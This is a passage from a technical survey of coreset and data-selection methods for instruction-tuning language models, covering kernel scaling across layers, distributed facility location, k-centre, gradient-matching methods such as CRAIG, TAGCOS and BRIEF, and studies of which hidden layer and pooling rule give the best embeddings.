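The RBF kernel depends on distances, and hidden states usually get longer from one layer to the next. Suppose the vectors at one layer are exactly c times as long as those at another and point in the same directions. Every squared distance is then c² times as large. If the first layer uses width γ, the second needs a width γ′ for which

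exp(−c²‖x_i − x_j‖² / γ′) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / γ)

This holds for every pair only if γ′ = c²γ. If the vectors double in length, the width must quadruple to keep the similarities unchanged.

Hidden states grow because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates that if every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared length after L layers is L. The typical length would then double between layers 8 and 32, so γ would have to quadruple. Growth can be faster in practice, because a later layer must produce a longer output to have much effect on an already long vector.

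The growth in hidden-state length varies widely between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that length increased by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base across the layers it studied. If distances grew at the same rate, γ would need to increase by factors of about 18, 2 and 19. Growth can be much larger when measured from the vectors that enter the first layer. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes an increase of several orders of magnitude from those vectors to the final layers.

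Comparing layers at a fixed γ therefore also changes the kernel. For a model like Qwen3-8B-Base, keeping γ = 0.002 when moving from an early layer to a late one would have about the same effect as cutting it to 0.0001 at the early layer, which is a bigger change than any in the sweep above. If the late layer then produced a worse subset, the cause could be a nearly diagonal table rather than the information in that layer.

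Clipped cosine avoids this problem because it ignores the vectors' lengths, but adding the same vector to all the embeddings can change it. For example, take two vectors of length 1 at right angles, and add to both the same vector of length 3, at right angles to each. Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.9, while the distance between them stays the same. The embeddings of many language models point in similar directions, a tendency called anisotropy. If the strength of this tendency varies between layers, so does the degree of saturation.

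Scaling every embedding to length 1 before using the RBF kernel removes the factor c, but a single γ may still not suit every layer. On such vectors, γ = 0.002 gives a similarity of 1/e at a cosine of 0.999. That width might suit a layer where most pairs are almost parallel but be far too narrow for one where they are spread out. Choosing γ separately for each layer, either from the gain curve or as a fixed multiple of the median squared distance between examples, would make the comparison fairer. The second method multiplies γ by c² when all the vectors become c times longer.

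### Pools too large for one table

A full table for n examples has n² entries. At four bytes per entry, a pool of 99,000 examples needs about 39 GB, which fits in the memory of a large server. A pool of 2 million, slightly smaller than the instruction-tuning data for Olmo 3, needs 16 TB.

The embeddings take much less space than the full similarity table. Embeddings for 2 million examples, at 4,096 numbers each, occupy 33 GB. A program could compute similarities when it needs them and discard them afterwards, but it would repeat many comparisons. The alternatives are to store only part of the table or to divide the pool.

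**Nearest-neighbour sparsification**, which Yao and colleagues use, keeps the t largest similarities in each row and treats the rest as zero. With t = 100 and eight bytes for each neighbour's identity and similarity, the matrix for 2 million examples takes only 1.6 GB. Gains are also faster to compute because the program skips the zeros.

Lindgren, Wu and Dimakis (2017), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Efficient Submodular Data Summarization*, proved how much this can cost. Suppose some set of βk examples includes at least one stored neighbour of every example in the pool. The best subset for the sparse table then scores at least 1/(1 + β) of the best possible score on the full table. The argument has three steps:

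1. Add the βk examples to the best subset for the full table. The score can't fall.
2. Every pool example now has a stored neighbour in the enlarged subset. Its closest chosen example is at least as similar as that neighbour, so the sparse table still contains the similarity that counts. The enlarged subset therefore scores the same on both tables.
3. The enlarged subset has (1 + β)k members. Because of diminishing returns, some k of them keep at least 1/(1 + β) of its score.

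In a collection of about 7,000 films, Lindgren and colleagues found that when t was 150, which keeps about 2% of the table, ten films were enough to include a stored neighbour of every film. Their budget was 40 films, so β is 0.25 and the guarantee is 80%. Greedy selection on the sparse table multiplies this by its usual 63%, which lowers the guarantee to about 51%.

More neighbours (t) are needed when the budget (k) is small relative to the pool (n). A suitable set always exists if t is on the order of n/(βk) × log(n/(βk)), and in the worst case t can't be much below n/(βk). With β = 0.1, n/(βk) is 22 when choosing 45,000 examples from 99,000, but 2,000 when choosing 10,000 from 2 million.

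Storing only a list of each example's nearest neighbours discards its similarity to everything else. If greedy selection chooses none of an example's stored neighbours, that example contributes zero, whether the closest chosen example is just outside the list or completely unrelated. Finding the exact neighbours also requires comparing every pair, even though the program stores only some of the results. Faster methods such as locality-sensitive hashing, which groups vectors that are probably similar, can miss some neighbours. Lindgren and colleagues suggest that hashing is better suited to a rule that keeps every similarity above a threshold. Under that rule, examples in crowded regions have long lists, and isolated ones may list only themselves.

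**Random partitioning** divides the pool into P blocks and selects k/P examples from each. Each block's table is P² times smaller than the full table. Dividing 2 million examples into 20 blocks replaces the 16 TB table with 20 tables of 40 GB each, which a single machine can process one after another. Renduchintala and colleagues used at least 1,500 blocks for pretraining text, and their scores showed no clear trend between 1,500 and 3,000 blocks.

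Partitioning loses the similarities between blocks, so selection in one block can't take account of choices in another. Suppose a pool has 20 unrelated topics, one slightly larger than the rest, and each of 20 blocks contributes one example. If the larger topic is the largest in every block, all 20 choices come from it and the other 19 topics are left out. *Distributed Submodular Maximization* (Mirzasoleiman, Karbasi and colleagues, 2014) notes that this approach can score worse than ordinary greedy selection by a factor on the order of the number of blocks. The problem is smaller when each block contributes thousands of examples, which leaves room for every large topic. Rare kinds of example remain difficult, because if ten near-copies fall into ten different blocks, each looks isolated in its own block and the final subset may contain several of them.

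**Distributed greedy selection** adds a second round to remove this redundancy. In GreeDi, an algorithm by Mirzasoleiman, Karbasi and colleagues, each of m machines selects k examples from its own block, instead of k/m. One machine then runs greedy selection on the combined results to choose the final k. GreeDi returns this subset or the best subset from a single machine, whichever scores higher.

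If examples are assigned to machines arbitrarily, GreeDi's worst-case guarantee weakens as the number of machines grows. Barbosa, Ene and colleagues (2015) proved in *The Power of Randomization* that random assignment guarantees an average of (1 − 1/e)/2, or about 32%, of the best score for any number of machines. This is half the guarantee for ordinary greedy selection, but the usual loss seems to be much smaller. In experiments on choosing representative examples, with an objective closely related to facility location, Mirzasoleiman and colleagues reached about 98% of the score of single-machine greedy selection.

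Facility location is also hard to distribute across machines because its score is a sum over the whole pool, which no single machine holds. In GreeDi, each machine therefore computes gains using only its own block, and the final round uses a random sample of the pool. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues proved that the resulting error is small if the pool is large enough and every member of the best subset has many close neighbours, which may not be true of rare examples.

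GreeDi also works poorly with the large budgets common in training. To choose 200,000 examples from 2 million with 20 machines, each machine would have to select 200,000 from a block of 100,000. The first round would discard nothing, so the final machine would receive the whole pool.

In *On Distributed Larger-Than-Memory Subset Selection With Pairwise Submodular Functions*, Böther, Sebastian and colleagues (2024) avoid the final machine by partitioning the data repeatedly. Each round removes some examples from every block, then randomly divides the rest into new blocks. Near-copies that start in different blocks may end up in the same block in a later round.

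They tested this on image datasets, using a scale where 100% is the score of ordinary greedy selection and 0% is the lowest score they observed. On CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 images, selection with two blocks scored 80% after one round and 98% after 32 rounds. With 16 blocks and a budget of 10% of the images, the score rose from 15% to 74%. Using fewer blocks as the pool shrank raised it to about 90%, even when starting with 32 blocks.

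Böther and colleagues ran the largest test on 13 billion embeddings, which they made by slightly altering those of 1.2 million real images. They used 16 blocks with 350 GB of memory each, and going from one round to eight raised the score by 8%. Their objective adds up a usefulness score for each chosen example and subtracts the similarities between chosen neighbours. It differs from facility location, and a machine can compute the gain from adding an example without looking at the rest of the pool. They have no proof of how close the repeated rounds come to the best score.

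## Other ways to build a coreset

Unlike facility location, the k-centre objective considers only the worst-represented example, which makes it cheaper to optimise but far more sensitive to outliers.

### k-centre

If d(i, j) is the distance between the embeddings of examples i and j, the covering radius of a subset S is

r(S) = max over i in V of [ min over j in S of d(i, j) ]

The best subset of size k is the one with the smallest radius. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) used this objective to choose which images people should label for an image classifier. The paper describes the objective as facility location with a maximum in place of the sum.

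Finding the smallest radius is NP-hard, but a simple algorithm called farthest-first comes reasonably close:

1. Choose any example to start, and record every other example's distance to it.
2. Add the example that is farthest from its closest chosen example.
3. Update the recorded distances and repeat step 2 until the subset has k examples.

Each step compares the pool with only one new example, so choosing 10,000 examples from 100,000 requires about a billion distance calculations. Plain greedy selection on facility location requires almost 10^14 comparisons for the same task.

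Teofilo Gonzalez proved in 1985 that the radius from farthest-first is at most twice the smallest possible. Suppose the algorithm has chosen k examples, and the worst-represented example in the pool is at distance r from the closest of them. Any two of these k + 1 examples are at least r apart, because each new choice was at least that far from the earlier ones. The best subset has only k members, so two of the k + 1 examples must have the same closest member. By the triangle inequality, their distances to it add up to at least r, so at least one of the two examples is r/2 or more away from it. The smallest possible radius is therefore at least r/2.

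(One minus the cosine doesn't obey the triangle inequality. For vectors at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the two short steps add up to 1, while the direct distance is 1.5. The guarantee does hold for ordinary distance between vectors of length 1.)

Suppose a pool has 50 near-identical arithmetic questions at position 0 on a line, 50 near-identical programming questions at position 4, and one outlier, a garbled text at position 20. With a budget of two, k-centre selects the garbled text and one question of either kind, for a radius of 4. Selecting one question of each kind would give a radius of 16, the distance from the garbled text to the nearest question. Facility location selects one question of each kind. With an RBF kernel of width 16, an arithmetic and a programming question have similarity 0.37, so one of each scores 100, while one question and the garbled text score about 69. A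 third pick would let k-centre represent both kinds of question, but hundreds of garbled texts, all unlike one another, could fill hundreds of places in a real subset.

Sener and Savarese justified k-centre with a theorem about classifiers. It assumes that the loss and the probability of each class change gradually with the input, and that the trained model has zero loss on every chosen example. With probability at least 1 − p, the average loss on the pool is then at most

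r(S) × (λ₁ + λ₂LC) + √( L² ln(1/p) / 2n )

Here λ₁ and λ₂ limit how fast the loss and the class probabilities can change, L is the largest possible loss, and C is the number of classes. The number of labels doesn't appear, so labelling another image improves the bound only if it reduces the radius.

This bound treats every example as if it were as far from the subset as the farthest one. The same argument works with each example's own distance, and the average of those distances can't exceed the largest. Minimising the average is a form of facility location, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer k-centre. The bound is also of little use for language models, which choose among perhaps 100,000 tokens. With C that large, it is informative only if the radius is tiny.

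### Sampling from clusters

Clustering methods divide the pool into groups of similar examples and draw from each group. The usual algorithm, k-means, looks for K clusters that minimise

Φ = sum over i in V of ‖x_i − μ_i‖²

where μ_i is the mean embedding of the cluster that contains example i. It assigns every example to the nearest mean, recomputes the means, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. For a million examples and 100 clusters, one round takes 100 million distances.

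A cluster's mean is usually not an actual example, so k-means needs a second rule for choosing the subset. One option is to draw at random from every cluster in proportion to its size. If a tenth of the pool is programming and forms its own cluster, a draw of 100 contains exactly ten programming tasks, whereas the number would vary by chance in an ordinary random draw. Drawing the same number from every cluster instead gives rare kinds of examples a larger share than they have in the pool. With either method, the subset can still include near-copies from the same cluster.

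Another option is to take the examples closest to each cluster's mean. *TAGCOS* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama 2 7B, choosing 5% of about a million instruction examples. The average over three benchmarks was 45.95 with last-layer Llama embeddings and 45.70 with BERT embeddings, compared with 46.79 for a random subset. The paper calls the method K-Center, although it doesn't minimise the largest distance. The scores may be low because examples near a mean resemble one another, so the subset leaves out the edges of each cluster.

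Cluster shares can also change during training. kMQ, a 2024 method, draws at random from weighted clusters and adjusts the weights before each epoch (a pass through the training data). *GRACE* (Tang, Li and Chen, 2026) tested kMQ on MathInstruct, a pool of 262,000 mathematics examples, and found that it beat a fixed random subset in only one of six comparisons.

### Sensitivity sampling

Sensitivity sampling uses clusters and the model's loss to choose examples. It draws more often from regions where the loss is probably high, then gives those examples less weight to compensate. In 2024, Kyriakos Axiotis, Vincent Cohen-Addad and colleagues proved a guarantee for a version that needs the loss only at the K cluster centres to set the sampling probabilities.

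Their theorem assumes that the loss varies smoothly with the embedding. For k-means, the condition is that every example i in a cluster with centre c satisfies

|loss(i) − loss(c)| ≤ λ‖x_i − x_c‖²

for some constant λ. The method samples example i with probability proportional to loss(c) + λ‖x_i − x_c‖², which is an upper limit on loss(i). It then weights the example by the inverse of that probability. With the K centres and about 1/ε² sampled examples, the weighted loss typically differs from the pool's total loss by at most

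ε × (total loss on the pool + λΦ)

The weights make the estimate correct on average. The error stays small because an example with a high loss must also have a high probability of selection, so no single draw can add an unexpectedly large amount.

For example, suppose 900 examples form a tight cluster with a loss of 0.5 at its centre, and another 100 form a tight cluster with a loss of 4.5. Each cluster has a total loss of 450, so a sample of 100 would take about 50 from each. The examples from the large cluster would have weight 18, and those from the small one weight 2. A uniform sample would take only about ten from the small cluster.

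The smoothness condition can easily fail for instruction data. Two answers to the same question, one correct and one wrong by a single digit, may have nearly identical embeddings but very different losses. The guarantee also holds only for the loss of one fixed model, and training changes that loss.

### Matching the gradient

CRAIG (Baharan Mirzasoleiman, Jeff Bilmes and Jure Leskovec, 2020) compares examples by their gradients. An example's gradient lists how fast its loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and a basic training step moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient. If a weighted subset had the same total gradient as the pool at every step, training on either would produce the same model.

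CRAIG limits the difference between the two totals. Let g_i be the gradient of example i. Assign every pool example i to some chosen example c(i), and let the weight w_j be the number of pool examples assigned to j. Then

‖Σ_i g_i − Σ_j w_j g_j‖ = ‖Σ_i (g_i − g_c(i))‖ ≤ Σ_i ‖g_i − g_c(i)‖

The right-hand side is smallest when each pool example goes to the chosen example with the closest gradient. Minimising it is the same as maximising

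sum over i in V of [ max over j in S of (D − ‖g_i − g_j‖) ]

where D is a constant at least as large as any of the distances. This is facility location, with D minus the distance as the similarity.

The bound can be much larger than the actual error because errors in opposite directions cancel in the total but not in the sum of distances. If two examples have gradients −1 and 1, and a chosen example with gradient 0 represents both, the bound is 2 and the error is 0.

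Random subsets benefit from this cancellation too. Let σ be the typical distance of a gradient from the pool's mean. A random subset of size k, with every example weighted n/k, has a typical error of about nσ/√k, which is nσ/100 for k = 10,000. CRAIG's bound would be that small only if the average pool example were within σ/100 of a chosen one. That seems unlikely for gradients with millions of entries, unless the pool is mostly near-copies.

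Greedy selection's 63% guarantee applies to the facility-location score, not to the error. If the best subset scores 95% of the maximum, nD, its summed distance is 5% of nD. A subset with 63% of the best subset's score would have a summed distance of about 40% of nD, eight times as large.

The bound holds throughout training only if the distance between two examples is defined as the largest it could be at any parameter setting that training might reach. Nobody can compute that for a language model, so in practice selection methods use gradients from one or a few checkpoints.

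### Replacing gradients with embeddings

A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so many methods use embeddings instead. The gradient argument applies to embeddings only if examples with close embeddings also have close gradients.

The last step of a language model shows why this can fail. Let h be the vector that the output matrix W turns into probabilities p for the next token. Let y be a vector with a 1 for the actual next token and zeros elsewhere. The gradient with respect to W contains every product of an entry of h and an entry of the prediction error, e = p − y. For two tokens, the distance between these gradients is at most

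‖e₁‖ ‖h₁ − h₂‖ + ‖h₂‖ ‖e₁ − e₂‖

Close hidden states make only the first term small. Suppose a model gives "Paris" probability 0.9 and "Lyon" probability 0.1 after "The capital of France is". If one training text continues with "Paris" and another with "Lyon", the hidden state h is the same in both, but the error on the entries for "Paris" and "Lyon" is (−0.1, 0.1) in the first text and (0.9, −0.9) in the second. The gradients point in opposite directions, and the one from the "Lyon" text is nine times as long.

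Tang and colleagues derive a related bound for the weights of a transformer with a single layer:

‖g_i − g_j‖ ≤ c₁‖X_i − X_j‖ + c₂‖E_i‖ + c₂‖E_j‖

X_i holds the token vectors that enter the layer, E_i holds the prediction errors for all tokens of example i, and c₁ and c₂ depend partly on the model's weights. They use this bound to justify a selector based on both how representative an example is and how large its prediction error is.

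The bound gives only weak support for using embeddings. X_i − X_j compares two texts position by position, so adding one word at the start of a text can put it far from the original. The error terms also remain in the bound when two examples are identical, even though their gradients are equal.

GRACE compares examples by the cosine similarity of their last-layer hidden states, averaged over all tokens, in models with dozens of layers. The bound uses different quantities. Tang and colleagues chose the last layer because, they say, it provides more semantic and contextual information, but they didn't test any others. GRACE also gives every chosen example equal weight in training, whereas the gradient argument requires weighting each one by the number of examples it represents.

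The GRACE objective is a weighted sum of two scores. One is facility location on the averaged hidden states. The other sums a value based on each chosen example's prediction error. Moderately difficult examples usually get the highest values, although under the bound the examples with the smallest errors would get them. GRACE selects a new subset several times during training. When the errors on recently used examples have changed enough, it recomputes the values for a small part of the pool and passes the changes on to similar examples.

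Tang and colleagues tested GRACE on MathInstruct with Phi-2, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, all released before 2025, using 10% of the usual training steps. GRACE beat a random subset by 1.2 to 2.2 points on tests related to the training sources and by 3.7 to 6.5 points on other mathematics tests.

Most of that gain came from the prediction errors. Tang and colleagues also ran GRACE on Phi-2 and Llama 2 with only the facility-location part of the objective. On the tests related to the training sources, this version beat random selection by 0.1 points with each model. On the other tests, it gained 2.2 points with Phi-2 and 0.8 with Llama 2. They report no standard errors, so the smaller differences may be noise.

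### TAGCOS

TAGCOS, by Zhang and colleagues, uses compressed gradients. It first trains the model on a random 5% of the pool, updating only added parameters, which number less than 2% of the model's own. It then computes each example's gradient for those parameters and reduces it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves distances. The compressed gradients for their pool of 1.07 million examples occupy 35 GB.

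k-means sorts these gradients into 100 clusters, and each cluster receives a share of the budget in proportion to its size. Within a cluster, TAGCOS tries to match the average gradient directly, using an algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit:

1. Find the part of the average gradient that the chosen examples don't yet reproduce.
2. Add the example whose gradient best matches that part.
3. Recalculate the weights of all chosen examples, and repeat.

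This procedure can take advantage of errors that cancel, which CRAIG's summed distances ignore.

With Llama 2 7B and 5% of the pool, TAGCOS averaged 48.35 on three benchmarks, compared with 46.79 for a random subset and 49.58 for the full pool. The gain depended on the settings. Varying the number of clusters from 10 to 200 gave averages between 46.48 and 48.35. Taking the gradients from checkpoints across the whole initial training run, instead of only the early part, lowered the average to 46.61, slightly below random selection. Matching pursuit without clusters averaged only 46.82.

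Later tests by other groups were less favourable. In Tang and colleagues' MathInstruct experiments, TAGCOS scored below a random subset in all six comparisons, by 1.5 to 8.8 points. It also took longer than any other method they tested, mainly because it had to compute gradients. Zhang and colleagues themselves name gradient computation as the main obstacle to using TAGCOS on larger pools.

### BRIEF

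Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BRIEF*, return to CRAIG's facility-location objective but split the loss into two parts. The first is the loss on the response when the model doesn't see the instruction. The second is the change in loss when it does:

−log p(response | instruction) = −log p(response) − log [ p(response | instruction) / p(response) ]

If a one-token response has probability 0.1 without its instruction and 0.5 with it, its loss is 2.30 without the instruction, and adding the instruction changes that by −1.61, which gives the ordinary loss of 0.69. Shen and colleagues associate the first part, 2.30, with knowledge and the second, −1.61, with following instructions.

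BRIEF computes a gradient for each part, after first training the model on a random 5% of the pool. It then combines the two gradient distances into one:

d(i, j) = d_knowledge(i, j) / α + d_instruction(i, j) / (1 − α)

For a given α between 0 and 1, greedy selection chooses the subset that minimises the sum of these distances from each pool example to its closest chosen example. The method repeats this selection for different values of α and keeps the value with the lowest error bound. It then weights each chosen example by the number of pool examples it represents.

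The argument for the split is that a subset can match the total gradient even when it has large, opposite errors on the two parts. However, a basic training step depends only on the total, so if the errors cancel, the step is the same as on the full pool. This argument therefore doesn't by itself explain why controlling each part should help.

The results are nevertheless the strongest of any gradient method described here. Shen and colleagues chose 5% of the about 900,000 examples in the Tulu 3 instruction-tuning data and averaged the scores over nine benchmarks and three runs. Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo date from 2024, and Qwen3 from 2025.

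| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Mistral Nemo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.4 | 60.1 | 38.6 |
| TAGCOS | 37.3 | 60.2 | 38.9 |
| CRAIG | 38.9 | 60.7 | 39.1 |
| BRIEF | 42.1 | 63.4 | 41.0 |

CRAIG gained only about half a point over random selection, while BRIEF gained 2.4 to 3.7 points. Controlling both parts explains only some of this difference, because with Llama, subsets chosen using the gradient of just one part still scored 40.1 or 40.6, above CRAIG. Without the initial training, BRIEF's Qwen3 score fell to 60.1, the same as random selection.

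Computing the gradients takes far more computation than training on the subset. The next table shows the Llama score and the total computation, including selection, in units of 10^18 operations.

| Training data | Score, 1 epoch | Computing, 1 epoch | Score, 4 epochs | Computing, 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 36.5 | 1.6 | 38.4 | 6.1 |
| CRAIG 5% | 36.9 | 15.5 | 38.9 | 20.3 |
| BRIEF 5% | 40.0 | 27.7 | 42.1 | 32.2 |
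| Full pool | 40.9 | 29.0 | 42.9 | 123.6 |

For a single epoch, BRIEF takes almost as much compute as training on the full pool and scores lower. It looks better over four epochs, where it scores 1.2 points higher than one epoch on the full pool and uses about 11% more compute. With the same compute, a model could train for four epochs on a random subset of about a quarter of the pool, but this table doesn't include that comparison.

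### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process gives each subset S a probability proportional to det(K_S), the determinant of the similarity matrix for the examples in S, which is larger when the examples differ more from one another. For two examples with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it is 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9 and 0.99 for a similarity of 0.1. To build a coreset, one looks for the subset of size k with the largest determinant, usually with a greedy algorithm.

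Unlike facility location, the determinant doesn't measure how well the subset represents the rest of the pool. In the earlier example, the poem and the Python request have similarity 0.1, as do the first percentage question and the Python request, so both pairs have determinant 0.99. The first pair has a facility-location score of only 2.6, compared with 3.9 for the second, because it represents none of the three percentage questions well.

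Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) applied this method to instruction data in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*. They point out that if the similarity table is made from inner products of embeddings with 4,096 entries, every subset of more than 4,096 examples has determinant zero, so the table can't be used to select larger subsets. They use an RBF kernel to avoid this, and can multiply each example's similarities by a quality score to balance quality against diversity.

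Their greedy algorithm takes time proportional to the pool size, the budget and the length of the vectors. They consider it practical for several hundred thousand examples. The logarithm of the determinant is submodular, but with an RBF kernel, adding an example can never raise it. The usual 63% guarantee doesn't apply because the function isn't monotone increasing.

Wang and colleagues also found in their first experiments that methods for selecting diverse gradients favoured short responses and examples with very long gradients. Averaging over tokens probably contributes, because if token gradients are roughly independent, the average over 400 tokens is about a tenth as long as the average over four. Scaling every gradient to length 1 removes these differences in length, and the researchers found that diversity measured on the scaled gradients correlated with how well the trained models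 followed instructions.

One diversity measure compares a dataset with a maximally diverse reference, such as random points on a sphere. Meaningless examples scattered in all directions would count as highly diverse, so the measure needs a separate check on quality.

### MIG and label graphs

*MIG* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses labels instead of distances between examples. One language model tags each example with topics and tasks, and another model scores the example's quality. A graph links labels with similar meanings, so an example with one label also counts partly towards the labels linked to it. The objective adds up the quality scores under each label, raises each total to the power 0.8, and sums the results over all labels.

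The power produces diminishing returns. If every example has quality 1 and a single label with no neighbours, the first example with that label adds 1 to the objective, the second adds 0.74 and the tenth adds 0.51. The objective is submodular, and greedy selection needs only the current total for each label. Kirchhoff and Bilmes similarly used counts of word sequences to avoid comparing all pairs of sentences.

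One of Chen and colleagues' two objections to facility location on embeddings is that comparing pairs of examples is slow. To select 50,000 examples from the Tulu 3 pool, their method, MIG, took about 1/190 of the time of QDIT, which adds a quality score to facility location. Sparse tables and random partitioning can narrow this gap, and MIG also requires models to label and score the entire pool first.

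Their other objection is that distances between embeddings may miss the intent of a complex instruction. Labels can miss it too, because MIG can't distinguish between two examples with the same labels and quality scores. With Llama 3.1 8B, MIG averaged 55.3 on nine benchmarks, compared with 53.1 for QDIT and 51.8 for a single random subset. However, the number of labels, the similarity threshold and the strength of the links between labels were the best values from sweeps on those same benchmarks, where other values gave 52.6 to 54.9. MIG also differs from QDIT in both representation and objective, so the comparison can't show whether the embeddings caused QDIT's lower score.

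## How hidden states become embeddings, and what each layer encodes

The embedding of a training example depends on which model processes the text, which layer supplies the hidden states, which part of the example is included, and how the hidden states are pooled into one vector.

The model that produces the embeddings can differ from the one the developer plans to train. Ivison and colleagues selected data with eight models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and trained eight models on each selection. The average score varied only from 60.5 to 63.0 across the selecting models. Llama 2 7B gave the highest average and Llama 2 13B the lowest, so using a larger model didn't reliably produce a better selection.

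### Tokens and pooling

Each layer changes a token's hidden state by adding the outputs of two components. The attention component brings in information from other tokens, as a weighted sum of vectors computed from them. The feed-forward component then processes each token separately. In a decoder-only model, attention gives later tokens zero weight because the model has to predict them. As a result, only the last token can draw on the whole text. In the earlier sky example, the first token has the same hidden state at a given layer as it would in any other text that begins with "Why".

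In encoder models such as BERT, every token's hidden state can reflect the whole text. González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak (2025), in *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training*, note that BERT has a special classification token to represent the text, but its vector usually works poorly without further training.

In a decoder-only model, a plain average gives early tokens, which lack context, as much weight as late ones. RDS+, the selection method of Ivison and colleagues, uses a position-weighted average that gives later tokens more weight, a compromise between a plain average and keeping only the last token. In an 18-token text, the second half has 74% of the total weight.

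This weighting also favours the response, because it comes after the instruction. If the instruction takes up the first 6 of 18 tokens, it gets 12% of the weight, compared with 33% in a plain average. A 50-token question followed by a 950-token answer gets 0.25% of the weight. The question influences the embedding more than this suggests, because the answer's hidden states depend on it.

Ivison and colleagues compared several versions of the embedding by choosing 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 for each of seven benchmarks and training Llama 2 7B on them.

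| Text and pooling | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whole example, position-weighted average | 46.4 |
| Whole example, plain average | 45.8 |
| Whole example, last token | 45.4 |
| Response only | 45.1 |
| Instruction only | 43.2 |

Each score comes from single training runs, so the one-point spread between pooling rules may be noise. Leaving the response out of the embedding made a larger difference, lowering the score by 3.2 points. If that result holds more widely, it would put methods that choose which prompts to have answered at a disadvantage, since they have only the instruction to embed.

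Averaging also did well in a test of whether embeddings reflect meaning or wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. For "the dog chased the cat", a paraphrase might be "the cat was pursued by the dog" and a distractor "the cat chased the dog". An embedding method passes if it places the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either is to the distractor. With Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, plain averages generally passed more often than last-token embeddings.

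Other methods work around the left-to-right restriction. One feeds the text to the model twice and averages only the hidden states of the second copy, whose tokens can attend to the whole first copy. Another prompts the model to sum up the text in one word and uses the hidden state from which it would predict that word. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) has the model continue the text and averages the hidden states of the continuation. This gave better embeddings than using the original text. Duplicating or continuing every text in a pool of millions would considerably increase the compute needed to embed it.

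### Why the last layer is the default, and why it may be a poor choice

According to *LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most methods that build embeddings from a language model use its final layer. Several of the data-selection methods described earlier, including RDS+ and GRACE, do the same. In the comparison above, Ivison and colleagues varied the text and the pooling but not the layer.

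The convention makes sense if each layer improves on the one before, but the model turns the last layer's hidden state directly into probabilities for the next token. Training therefore favours information that distinguishes the correct next token from the alternatives, which need not be information about the text's subject.

*LLM-based Embeddings* illustrates this with two sentences. In one, a CEO calls a deal "done" after months of negotiations, and in the other, a surgeon calls a procedure "done" after a patient's recovery. Just before the final word, the model should assign high probability to much the same words in both, such as "done", "complete" or "successful". The last-layer hidden states at that point may therefore be close together, even though one sentence is about business and the other about medicine.

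Complete training examples may have a similar problem. An end-of-text marker could follow almost any response, so the last token's hidden state is used to predict much the same thing whatever the topic. Averaging the hidden states of all tokens should weaken this effect, because their next tokens differ.

### Studies that compare layers

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for using an earlier layer. The study tested embeddings from every layer on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), covering classification, clustering and reranking. The models, all from before 2025, included the decoder-only Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, which processes text with a running state instead of attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last. The average advantage was between 2% and 16%, and the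 best layer was often near the middle.

Skean and colleagues connect this result to compression. For each text, they measure how evenly the token vectors spread over different directions:

entropy = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along direction i. Two directions with equal shares give an entropy of 0.69, and four give 1.39. Entropy dips in the middle layers of Pythia but not in those of BERT. Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as the model discarding noise while keeping the important features. Image models gave some support for the idea that next-token training is responsible. One trained to predict the next patch of a picture did best at intermediate layers, while four trained in other ways improved through the last layer.

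Part of the advantage comes from choosing the best layer after seeing the scores. With dozens of layers, one will often beat the last layer by chance, although chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 16%.

Rizwan and colleagues later ran MTEB on every layer too, using Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two recent embedding models, but got different results for the middle layers. Performance on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity fell at 40% to 60% of the model's depth, where Skean and colleagues had found it strongest. It usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. Clustering generally improved with depth, and reranking hardly changed. The mix of tasks can therefore explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it, since both studies included classification.

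Rizwan and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify each token from its hidden state. This was easy in the earliest layers and hardest near the middle. Texts that shared many words looked too similar at every depth, though less so in late layers. For data selection, this suggests that an early layer might group arithmetic problems by template wording and separate two problems that need the same method.

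The best layer also depends on pooling. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, trained classifiers on the layers of 25 small models across 13 datasets. The best layer was in the first third of the model in 61% of cases with plain averaging, and in the last third in 67% of cases with the classification token. In 12 encoders, the best layer beat the last by 3.0 points on average. A rule that chose a layer without using labels gained 1.2 points, which is closer to what a user could expect in practice.

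Their evidence on decoder-only models is more limited. They tested four models, only on multiple-choice questions, and the best layer scored about 1.6 points higher than the last layer.

Other uses favour other layers:

| Study | Model | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReverseEOL* (2026) | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B | Sentence similarity | Last layer consistently below the best; the one before it best or close to it |
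| *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) | ERNIE-4.5-0.3B | Finding topics in news posts | Last layer best overall, by small margins |
| *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) | Mistral 7B | Guiding an image generator | Layer 15 better than the first, last or second-to-last |

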